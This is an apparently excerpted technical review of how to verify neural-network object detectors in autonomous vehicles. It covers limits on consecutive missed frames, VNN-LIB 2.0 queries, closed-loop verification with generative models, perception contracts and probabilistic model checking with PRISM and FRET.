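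Some useful properties compare a network's outputs on two inputs. For example, a network that estimates the size of a database query's result should give a larger output for a larger input, and checking this takes two evaluations of the same network. Under VNN-LIB 1.0, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into one larger file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier cannot reuse results about one copy for the other, and that the merged file is not the one that runs in the product.

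*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announces a version that allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs for each network, and conditions on values inside a network. The keyword "equal-to" declares that two networks are the same file. The question is always whether some assignment of values to all the inputs makes every condition true. Conditions can use "and", "or", comparisons and arithmetic, but not "for every" or "there is", and the number of variables is fixed, so one query covers a fixed number of frames.

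All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 query, and four of the six in the extended track came only in that version. Tools handled most of the new queries and fell back on the old format when a query contained something they did not support. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe limits how many frames in a row a detector can miss.

### The missing relation

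The case against relying on single-input properties has two premises:

1. Whether a detector can miss an object in *k* successive frames depends on which frames it misses and on which frames can follow one another.
2. A single-input property says something about the frames a detector misses, but nothing about which frames can follow one another.

It follows that single-input properties cannot in general establish a run limit, even if someone proves every one that is true of the network.

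Verifying frames one at a time is enough only if the detector never misses in any possible frame. The order of the frames then doesn't matter, and every limit on runs of misses holds. But almost no real detector meets this condition, since a single missed frame violates it. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that an accurate image classifier can change its answer between successive video frames that look identical to a person. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) reports that changes between nearby frames lowered a standard detection score by a median of 14 points out of 100.

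Networks trained to be easy to verify also lack stability proofs for many inputs. One competition benchmark includes a classifier for small photographs that labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but its label is provably stable for only 66.0% of them when each pixel may change by up to 2/255.

The property is also stronger than a vehicle needs. In the stopped-car case, the tracker keeps tracking the car ahead through eight successive misses, so a detector could miss the car in thousands of frames without interrupting the braking, provided it never missed more than eight in a row.

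Weaker, probabilistic guarantees about single frames do not fill the gap. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) verified three properties of the small YOLO detector with a probabilistic method that takes about two minutes per property. The method draws 9,230 random inputs and guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that a random permitted change to the image preserves the property at least 99.9% of the time. This is in effect an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate around one image, but a miss rate does not show whether the rare failures would occur on successive frames.

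### A detector whose only input is distance

Suppose a detector's only input is the distance to a stopped car, and it should detect the car when it is between 40 m and 20 m away. The camera takes 30 images a second and the vehicle travels at 54 km/h, so the vehicle gets 0.5 m closer to the car between images.

One version of the detector misses the car in ten strips, each 0.2 m long, that start 1 m apart. The other misses it in a single 2 m strip. Both versions therefore miss the car over 2 m of the 20 m, and if the first frame can fall anywhere, both have an average miss rate of 10%.

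With ten strips, the detector cannot miss two frames in a row, because each strip is shorter than the 0.5 m between frames and the next frame always falls in the 0.8 m gap that follows. With the 2 m strip, it misses four frames in a row, or five if frames land exactly on both ends. If at most three successive misses are allowed, the first version passes and the second fails.

The next table repeats the calculation at other speeds.

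| Speed | Distance between frames | Longest run, ten strips | Longest run, one strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 0.15 m | 2 | 14 |
| 54 km/h | 0.5 m | 1 | 5 |
| 108 km/h | 1 m | 10 | 3 |

At 108 km/h, the distance travelled between frames equals the spacing between strips. If one frame lands in a strip, so do its neighbours, and the detector misses ten frames in a row. This happens in one approach out of five. At this speed, the version that looked safer at 54 km/h exceeds the limit of 3 consecutive misses, while the other version stays within it.

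The networks are the same in every row, so every single-input property that is true at 54 km/h is also true at 108 km/h. Only the frame spacing differs, and it changes whether the run limit is met. This proves that, for the toy detector, no list of single-input properties, however long, can determine whether the run limit is met without the frame spacing.

Single-input results are still useful once the spacing is known. A verifier could map the distances at which the detector fails, one query at a time, and an engineer could then calculate the longest run of failures by hand. This is easy when the input is a single number. For images, the engineer would also need to know how the picture changes as the car gets closer.

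### Copying the network

Nothing forces an engineer to verify one frame at a time, however. To rule out a run of *k* misses, the engineer can copy the network *k* times, give each copy one frame, and ask whether all the copies can fail together:

$$\exists\,(x_1,\dots,x_k)\in S:\quad f(x_1)\text{ misses}\;\wedge\;\dots\;\wedge\;f(x_k)\text{ misses}$$

Here *S* is the set of frame sequences that can occur. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", no run of *k* misses is possible in *S*. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query for two successive misses by the toy detector could look like this, leaving out the line that gives the version number:

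```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [1])
  (declare-output P real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  B real [1])
  (declare-output Q real [1]))
(assert (>= A[0] 20.5))
(assert (<= A[0] 40.0))
(assert (== B[0] (- A[0] 0.5)))
(assert (< P[0] 0.5))
(assert (< Q[0] 0.5))
```

A and B are the two distances, P and Q are the confidence scores, and a score below 0.5 counts as a miss. The line with "==" states the relation between frames, which a single-input query lacks. The answer is "unsatisfiable" for the version with ten strips. For the version with one strip, it is "satisfiable" with up to five copies and "unsatisfiable" with six.

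Window requirements can be checked the same way. A sequence breaks the 1-in-5 rule if any two misses are one, two, three or four frames apart, so four queries with two copies each are enough. The version with ten strips fails the query for misses two frames apart, because it can miss at 30 m and again at 29 m. At 54 km/h, it therefore breaks the 1-in-5 rule even though it meets a run limit of 1.

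The objection is therefore right that verifiers can express sequence properties. As long as the number of frames is fixed, a query with several copies can express a run limit, a window requirement or a first-detection deadline exactly. But without *S*, the copies add nothing. Suppose the query allows any *k* frames from *X* in any order. If the detector misses an image in *X*, the verifier can give that image to every copy, and all of them fail. So the query is satisfiable exactly when the single-input query is, however many copies it contains.

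The copies also make the problem larger. Most networks in the competition use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, an exact method may have to consider both cases. With 20 such neurons, there are up to about a million combinations. Fourteen copies of the network have 280 such neurons and up to about 2 × 10⁸⁴ combinations. No known method avoids this worst case in general. One competition benchmark encodes 3-SAT problems, a notoriously hard kind of logic puzzle, as small networks, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve those puzzles quickly.

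In practice the growth may be much slower. The verifier can discard any part of *S* once it has shown that one copy detects the object throughout that part. Successive frames also resemble each other, so results for one copy may help with the next, and "equal-to" lets the tool share them. No one has published measurements for a run of misses by an image detector, so the size of these savings is unknown. The small YOLO detector has 8,112 inputs, and fourteen copies have 113,568. By comparison, the networks in two of the benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0 have five inputs each.

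### Which sequences to allow

The usual way to build an input set for one image is to let each pixel change by a small amount. Doing this separately for each frame of a recorded clip is simple but gives the wrong set.

Verifying each frame separately allows sequences that would not occur. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame only if the image is slightly brightened, and in the next only if it is darkened. If each frame can change independently, the detector can miss the pedestrian in both. A change in exposure that lasts for both frames brightens or darkens them together, so it can cause a miss in only one. Random sensor noise varies from frame to frame, but it is very unlikely to form the most damaging pattern fourteen times in a row. A verifier that allows such sequences may fail to prove a limit on consecutive misses that the detector meets in practice.

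If the noise in one frame does not restrict the noise in the next, there is also no need to encode *k* copies of the detector in one query. All *k* frames can fail together exactly when each can fail alone, so *k* ordinary queries give the same answer. Ordinary queries can also limit consecutive misses in a single recording with little computation. If the verifier can prove that the detector finds the pedestrian in every tenth frame of the clip under any permitted noise, the detector cannot miss the pedestrian in more than nine consecutive frames of that clip.

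The set of permitted pixel changes leaves out most of what happens on the road. The clip fixes the speed, the starting distance and the pedestrian's clothes, and small pixel changes cannot alter them. When the edge of a dark car moves across a bright background, the affected pixels may change by a hundred brightness levels out of 255, but the set typically permits a change of only one to three.

The competition's MetaRoom benchmark describes motion more directly. It covers the images a camera would capture if it moved slightly, calculated from a detailed 3D scan of a room. A typical permitted movement is 0.00001 m, while a car at 60 km/h moves more than 50,000 times as far between two frames at 30 Hz. The benchmark also represents the movement as a separate range of values for each pixel, so it includes images that no single camera position could produce.

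Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, address the problem of separate changes. They write δ for the change to each pixel value in the clip and combine three kinds of constraint:

$$-\epsilon_i\le\delta_i\le\epsilon_i,\qquad \delta_j=\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i=0$$

One constraint limits how much a pixel can change, a second makes two pixels change by the same amount, and a third keeps a pixel unchanged. If the second constraint links each pixel in the first frame to the same pixel in every later frame, the changes to the whole clip have only as many free values as the changes to one frame.

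The gain is greatest for networks that combine frames. A motion detector, for example, might have a neuron that subtracts a pixel in one frame from the same pixel in the next. If each pixel can change separately by up to ε, the neuron's result can change by up to 2ε, but if both must change by the same amount, the result stays the same. For a weighted sum with weights $w_i$, requiring equal changes reduces the largest possible change in the result from $\epsilon\sum|w_i|$ to $\epsilon\,|\sum w_i|$. Varghese and colleagues calculate this exactly for the first layer and use looser bounds that take less computation for the rest. On video of human actions and of driving, their method proved up to 1.7 times as many predictions robust as standard range calculation with the same limit on pixel changes.

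A change shared across frames models a dirty lens better than an object in the scene. A sticker on the car ahead moves and grows in the image as the gap closes, and a one-to-one pairing of pixels can only approximate that. The query also covers only the recorded approach to the car. To cover other approaches, it needs a model of how the image depends on distance, such as the learned image generator that *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) connects to a controller and the vehicle's motion.

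### Networks that take video

Some networks take a whole clip as one input, and researchers have verified a few of them. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2020) studied a network that names the action in a clip. It extracts features from each 224 × 224-pixel frame and passes them to a second network with memory. The frames were one second apart.

They looked for the smallest change that alters the label, changing the optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel between adjacent frames) instead of the pixel values. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of squared changes. For a clip of a hammer throw, they proved that no change smaller than 52.95 alters the label, and found one of size 5,670.31 that does. The smallest change that alters the label could be anywhere between these figures, which differ by a factor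 of more than 100. Computing gradients, one step of the method, took about half an hour per frame.

Sasaki and colleagues extended set-based verification to changes in the video content in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (2025). They represent a set of clips as

$$x=c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad P\alpha\le q$$

where *c* is the recorded clip, each $v_i$ is a clip-sized pattern of change, and the inequalities limit the amounts $\alpha_i$. The method pushes this set through the network layer by layer and checks whether any clip in the final set could receive a different label.

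Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies four-frame clips of handwritten digits. Every pixel in every frame could change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255. At each size, the method proved 7 of 10 clips robust, averaging about 36 seconds each. It could not decide the other three because the sets it calculated were too wide. Ten clips are too few to estimate a success rate. Tumlin and colleagues also note that memory use and running time grow with the number and size of the frames.

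The formula can also describe changes shared across frames, such as a change in exposure, which is represented by one pattern $v_1$ that brightens all four frames equally by one amount $\alpha_1$. Motion is harder to describe because these sets contain every mixture of their members. If a set includes a clip with a car on the left and a clip with the car on the right, it also includes a clip with two half-transparent cars, so a proof would have to cover a scene that no camera will record.

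### Networks with memory

Verifying a detector that carries information from frame to frame requires a chain of copies of the network instead of separate ones. Each copy takes a frame and the previous copy's memory, and returns its detections and an updated memory. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this because it allows a network to have several inputs and outputs, and allows a condition to set one copy's output equal to the next copy's input.

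A query over a chain of frames must assume a starting memory, which depends on earlier frames that are not in the query. Suppose a detector's score is the average of its previous score and the new evidence, and a score below 0.5 is a miss. If the evidence is always 0.8 and the previous score can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is a previous score of 0. The next scores are then 0.4 and 0.6, so the detector misses at most one frame. If the engineer does not know the range of the memory and allows a previous score of −10, the next scores are −4.6, −1.9, −0.55, 0.13, 0.46 and 0.63. The proof must then allow for five misses in a row, although no real sequence produces them. A useful proof therefore needs a separate argument about which memories can arise.

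Existing tools handle several kinds of network with memory. NNV, the tool that Tumlin and colleagues describe, has supported recurrent networks since its second version, and its third version also supports networks that process time series of varying length. These features extend what a verifier can calculate, but the user still has to state a run limit over successive outputs and supply the starting memory.

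### Why a robust clip is not a run limit

Robustness results for video usually concern a single label for the whole clip. A network may correctly and robustly label a four-second clip as containing a pedestrian who is visible for only one second. The label does not show in which frames a detector would have found the pedestrian, so it cannot be used to measure runs of consecutive detections or misses.

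Even for a detector that returns a list of objects for every frame, robustness usually means that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. If the detector misses a stopped car in fourteen successive frames, and still misses it in all fourteen under every permitted change, its output is robust in this sense. A limit on runs of missed frames instead requires the detector to detect the car in at least one of those frames.

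With that condition, a proof for one clip limits how many frames in a row the detector can miss in that clip and its close variants, but it does not cover the same approach begun half a metre later. In the toy example at 108 km/h, such a shift can turn an approach with no misses into one with ten consecutive misses.

When a video network runs continuously, its successive inputs overlap. A proof about each input on its own does not account for that overlap, just as a proof about single images does not account for their order. To rule out 14 consecutive misses by a network with a four-frame input, the verification query must include 14 copies of the network and a set of 17-frame sequences that could really occur.

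## Verifying the detector together with the motion it sees

To rule out several misses in a row, a verifier needs to know which sequences of frames can occur. These depend largely on how the car moves. If a car is 30 m from a stopped vehicle and its speed and braking rate are known, its distance at the next frame can be calculated. The detector's output also affects the motion, because if it misses the vehicle, the car may stop braking. Researchers therefore verify the whole loop. The car's state, such as its distance and speed, determines the image, the network turns the image into an output, the controller turns the output into a command, and the command changes the state.

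Engineers can write down every link in this loop except the one from the state to the image. No formula describes all the images a camera could take of a car 30 m away. The methods below replace this link with a network that generates images, a bound on the perception error, or a table of error probabilities.

### Generating the images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The network estimates both from an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a steering angle.

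Katz and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It takes a state and returns an image that the camera might record there. Two further inputs, called latent variables, stand for whatever else varies in the image. Connecting the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The analysis then has four steps:

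1. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce, for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next step.
4. Repeat from those cells until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

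If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the reachable set shrinks and settles near the centre line after 16 s. From then on, no cell in the set leads outside it. The proof therefore covers taxiing of any length, whereas a query with copies of the network covers only a fixed number of frames.

### Rounding up to whole cells

This method rounds the reachable states up to whole cells after each step, and the rounding errors accumulate. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found an extreme case in an emergency braking system whose network converts an image directly into a braking force. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 × 100 cells. When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, including the one where the car is almost 60 m away and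 barely moving.

The cells are 0.6 m wide, and a car at 0.3 m/s moves only 1.5 cm in a step of 0.05 s. But if it starts at the edge of its cell, it can cross into the next one. The analysis must then assume the car could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far edge. After about 100 such steps, or 5 s, the car appears to reach the obstacle, although it could have travelled only 1.5 m.

Cai and colleagues reduced the error in two ways. They added the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer, so that the analysis preserves which states lead to which commands. They also chained several steps of generator, controller and motion into one network, and rounded only at the end of the chain. This is the construction with *k* copies, and here the generator and the equations of motion relate the frames.

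| Method | Taxiing: cells still reachable at the end | Braking: cells proved safe, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 661 | – |
| 1 step with motion included | 383 | 0 |
| 2 steps in a chain | 240 | 384 |
| 3 steps in a chain | – | 2,669 |

For taxiing, a smaller number is better because it locates the aircraft more precisely. For braking, the car crashed in simulation from 3,463 cells, and another 3,868 remained undecided even with three steps. Longer chains took too long to analyse. Slowing the controller from 20 to 5 decisions a second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car then moves farther between roundings. However, the slower controller crashed in simulation from 4.4% more cells, so it was easier to verify but braked slightly worse.

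### Do the generated images cover the real ones?

These proofs assume that the generator can produce every image the camera might record. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

Katz and colleagues tested the assumption by finding, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. The test exposed a flaw in one of their early generators, which produced mostly images taken between the painted dashes of the centre line. A proof with that generator would have been weaker, and probably easier to obtain, since a smaller set of images contains fewer counterexamples.

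Even Katz and colleagues' better generator does not reproduce the training images exactly, so the proof does not strictly cover those images. An engineer could cover them by allowing each generated image to change by the largest distance found in the test, but the paper leaves this combination of generated images and pixel noise to future work. The combination would still not cover conditions absent from the training images, which all came from one 200 m stretch of a simulated runway.

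In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) use geometry to calculate images from the state instead of training a generator. Their method can reliably bound the images for effects that geometry describes. Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models unsuitable for complex scenes.

In both studies, the latent variables can take new values at every step. In the taxiing example, they mainly represent how much of a centre-line dash is visible, which in reality changes in a fixed order as the aircraft rolls forward. Letting them vary freely is safe because the permitted orders include the real one, but they also include impossible ones, which can make a proof fail. If a latent variable represented fog, holding it constant along the chain would exclude sequences in which the fog comes and goes twenty times a second.

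Neither network returns a list of objects, so neither study counts misses. To prove a run limit this way, an engineer could connect the generator to a detector and add a count of consecutive misses to the state. Each miss increases the count by one, and a detection resets it to zero. The run limit holds if no reachable state has a count above the limit.

### Bounding the error

Many perception systems are too large for a verifier. A perception contract avoids analysing the network by describing only how wrong its output can be. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function *M* that gives a set of permitted outputs for each true state *x*. It must meet two conditions:

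- Conformance: in every state *x* and environment *e* under consideration, the real output *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe if, in every frame, the controller receives any output from *M*(*x*).

Engineers can prove correctness from the controller's code and the equations of motion. They check conformance on data.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) calculate how large a network's error can be without taking a lane-following car out of a required set of states. They then measure how often the network's error is within that bound. The safety proof holds by construction for errors within the bound, but the network may exceed it. Over 90% of outputs were within the bound in some conditions, and far fewer in others.

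Li and colleagues make the bound wide enough to include a chosen share of the measured outputs, then calculate whether the vehicle stays safe. If it might not, they remove the environments with the largest errors, split the starting states into smaller sets, and repeat the calculation.

Their main example is an aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 km away and has to stay inside a narrowing corridor. They aimed for 90% conformance, with a 1% margin for sampling error and 99.9% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai also used for the runway sign, gives a requirement of about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. After twelve rounds they had a contract that keeps the aircraft in the corridor, with 92.4% of outputs conforming. The procedure excluded most dim lighting and some bright conditions in which glare hid the runway markings. In simulation, all 30 landings in the remaining conditions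 stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions left it.

The proof, however, assumes that every output conforms to the contract. The 30 safe landings produced about 30,000 outputs, of which 29,590 conformed, so an average of about 14 outputs per landing did not. Strictly, the theorem does not cover a landing with even one nonconforming output. An aircraft can probably tolerate 14 scattered errors, but 14 in a row might carry it out of the corridor, and the conformance percentage, like a per-frame miss rate, would be the same in both cases. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading such a percentage as the probability that the system is safe.

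Perception with memory complicates the check further. In Li and colleagues' other example, a racing drone estimates its position from earlier images as well as the current one, so its error depends on the route it has flown. They collected their samples along the planned route, so a contract built from these samples may not hold on a different route.

### Using a contract while driving

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a contract in reverse. When the networks output a distance to the car ahead and a position in the lane, the software estimates which true states could have produced those values. It then controls the car as if the riskiest of those states were the true one.

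The tests used the CARLA simulator with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, every run was safe. With the real networks, 45 runs ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these safe, and those runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the estimated set did not always contain the true state, so the assumption behind the guarantee failed. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

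The method needs a report from the detector, but in one of the bad-weather scenes the detector misses a vehicle entirely. If "nothing detected" counted as a report, the states that could have produced it would include every position at which the detector can miss a car. The riskiest of these positions is close ahead, so the software would brake even on an empty road. It would have to use earlier frames to avoid this.

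### A contract that permits misses

The contracts of Hsieh and Li and their colleagues assume an estimate in every frame. Adding "no detection" to the permitted outputs does not work, because the proof must then allow the detector to miss every frame of an encounter. But a contract can also depend on *r*, the number of misses since the last detection:

$$M(x,r)=\begin{cases}\text{an estimate within the error bound, or no detection} & \text{if } r<R\\ \text{an estimate within the error bound} & \text{if } r=R\end{cases}$$

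Suppose a car measures its offset from the lane centre with an error of at most 0.1 m, and its steering removes 20% of the measured offset in each frame. An offset of *e* is then at most 0.8*e* + 0.02 after a frame with a detection. In a missed frame, the car drifts by up to 0.05 m. It must stay within 0.9 m of the centre, and the contract allows three misses in a row. The proof consists of one table:

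| Misses since the last detection | Largest possible offset |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 m |
| 1 | 0.75 m |
| 2 | 0.80 m |
| 3 | 0.85 m |

A miss adds at most 0.05 m to the offset and moves the car down one row. A detection in any row leaves an offset of at most 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.02 = 0.70 m, which returns the car to the top row. The contract forbids a miss in the bottom row. A car that starts within these limits therefore stays within them, in whatever order the permitted misses occur.

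If the run limit allows at most *R* misses in a row, the largest offset is 0.1 + 0.25*R* metres. Allowing four misses in a row would make it 1.10 m, so the proof would fail. Requiring at most three misses in any ten frames keeps the offset below 0.29 m, because seven detections must follow each group of three misses.

Testers can check this contract only on sequences, by counting the approaches in which the detector misses more than *R* frames in a row. The sample size is then the number of approaches, not the number of frames.

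### Every permitted pattern of misses

The lane example is a small case of verifying a controller under a weakly hard constraint. In each frame, the analysis considers both a detection and a miss, unless the constraint rules out the miss. The controller is safe if no resulting sequence ends in a crash. This result assumes that the detector meets the constraint, but it does not require probabilities or assume that misses are independent.

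The number of possible miss patterns doubles with every frame, but the analysis stays manageable because it can merge patterns that allow the same future misses. For a limit of 12 consecutive misses, it only has to track the length of the current run, from 0 to 12. For at most 2 misses in any 10 frames, it has to track where the misses fell in the last nine frames, which gives 46 combinations. Long windows that allow many misses give far more.

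The run limit of 13 for the stopped car came from a single interruption of braking, and checking every pattern changes that conclusion. If the detector repeatedly misses the stopped car for 12 frames and then finds it in one throughout the approach, each cycle lasts 1.3 s. The approaching car brakes for 1.0 s, then accelerates for 0.3 s because the tracker has dropped the stopped car. The table assumes an initial speed of 11.11 m/s, an initial distance of 34.7 m, and full emergency braking whenever the track exists.

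| Time | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 9.2 m/s | 22.4 m | 14.7 m |
| 2.6 s | 7.2 m/s | 12.7 m | 9.1 m |
| 3.9 s | 5.2 m/s | 5.4 m | 4.8 m |
| 5.2 s | 3.3 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.9 m |

The car hits the vehicle at about 2.5 m/s, although the detector never misses it in more than 12 consecutive frames. Limiting runs of misses to 13 is therefore not enough by itself. A limit of 8 would be enough because the tracker would then never drop the vehicle. Engineers could also keep the limit of 13 and require at most 13 misses in any 55 frames, the number of frames a full stop takes. Only one run of misses in that window could then be long enough to interrupt the braking.

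### Error tables in a Markov chain

A proof that covers every permitted pattern fails if even one of them, however unlikely, leads to a crash. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a violation is. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading. They grouped the possible values into a few classes, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its errors. The table gives the resulting probabilities for the three heading classes.

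| True class | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

These probabilities replace the camera and the network. Together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, they form a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. A program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35° away from it. The model's size depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network, so the method also works for very large networks.

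In *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on papers from 2021 and 2023, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray use the same approach for a car approaching a crosswalk. The car must stop if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. They took their error rates from PointPillars on the nuScenes recordings, with a separate table for each 10 m distance band. The detector returned nothing for about a third of the labelled pedestrians in every band up to 40 m.

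They also work backwards from a requirement on the whole system. In their example, the car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian *d* units away with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*). For a detection rate *T* of at least 0.6, they calculated that the controller achieves at least 1.58*T* − 0.622. Setting the second expression at or above the first gives

$$T\ge 1.02-0.063\,d$$

The detector must therefore find at least 96% of pedestrians at one unit and 71% at five. PointPillars correctly identified 64% of pedestrians within 10 m. The required probability in the example is also lenient at long range, falling to zero at ten units.

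### Giving the chain a memory

In both models, the chain draws a new error from the table at every step, regardless of what happened in the step before. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) likewise describes a system that draws its environment afresh at each time step. The method still assumes independence, even though it calculates probabilities for whole sequences.

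An engineer can fix this by adding a variable to the state that records whether the detector is currently missing the object, as in the two-state process for bursts of misses. At an average miss rate of one third, close to the measured rate for pedestrians, the chance of missing the object in ten consecutive frames is 0.002% if errors are independent between frames, but 13% if a miss repeats in the next frame with probability 0.9.

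The extra variable at most doubles the number of states, and according to Badithela and colleagues, existing programs have analysed chains with billions of states. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) already uses this kind of memory, adding to a TaxiNet model a safety monitor whose state carries over from one step to the next. If a cause such as unusual clothing lasts for the whole encounter, the engineer can add a variable whose value the model draws once at the start.

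Finding the new probabilities is harder. The 0.9 is an assumption, because an ordinary error table doesn't record the order of the frames. To measure it, testers would have to follow each pedestrian through consecutive frames at the detector's frame rate, but nuScenes is labeled only every half second. The confidence intervals that Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate for their probabilities account for the limited number of images but not for dependence between them.

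Badithela and colleagues leave tracking across frames to future work and expect it to improve their results. It probably would, since a tracker bridges short gaps in detection. But drawing errors afresh at each frame makes long gaps look far too rare, so the calculated probability could be too low or too high.

In the TaxiNet study, the chance of a safety abort depends on whether failures are independent from one image to the next. The system checks each image before using it, and 17.9% of images fail. After a failure it takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. If the limit is three and failures are independent, the chance that three given images all fail and trigger an abort is 0.6%. If each failure is followed by another with probability 0.8, for example because of bad weather, the chance is 11%.

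### Probabilistic requirements for a runway detector

Industry has begun to write requirements for such models. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic, to accept probabilities and produce formulas for PRISM. The extended tool could express 334 of the 391 requirements evaluated, including all 21 from the aerospace company RTX for a system that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. RTX used the formulas to analyse a PRISM model of the system.

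One RTX requirement concerns other traffic entering the runway, called an incursion. Whenever there is an incursion, the detector must find it within 10 time steps with a probability above 0.9999:

$$P_{\ge1}\big[\Box\,(\text{incursion}\rightarrow P_{>0.9999}[\Diamond_{\le10}\,\text{detected}])\big]$$

This is the run-limit formula with a probability added. The keyword "whenever" starts a new countdown in every frame of the incursion. FRET's alternative, "upon", starts one only when the incursion begins, which sets a deadline for the first detection.

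Whether a detector passes depends on how the model treats repeated misses. Suppose "detected" refers to the current frame, and let *r* be the probability that one miss is followed by another. If the current frame is a miss, the chance of ten more in a row is *r*¹⁰. The formula requires this to be below 0.0001, so *r* must be below 0.398. If the model draws errors independently in each frame, *r* is the miss rate, and a detector that misses 39% of frames passes. If *r* is 0.9, the chance of ten more misses is 35%, and the detector fails however rarely a miss begins, because the formula must also hold in frames where the detector misses.

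FRET removes ambiguity from the formula, but engineers still have to check that the formula matches what they meant. The researchers and RTX spent about 30 hours discussing the 21 requirements. In the published list, the English version of a related requirement still sets the probability threshold at "0.99%", while the formula has 0.9999.
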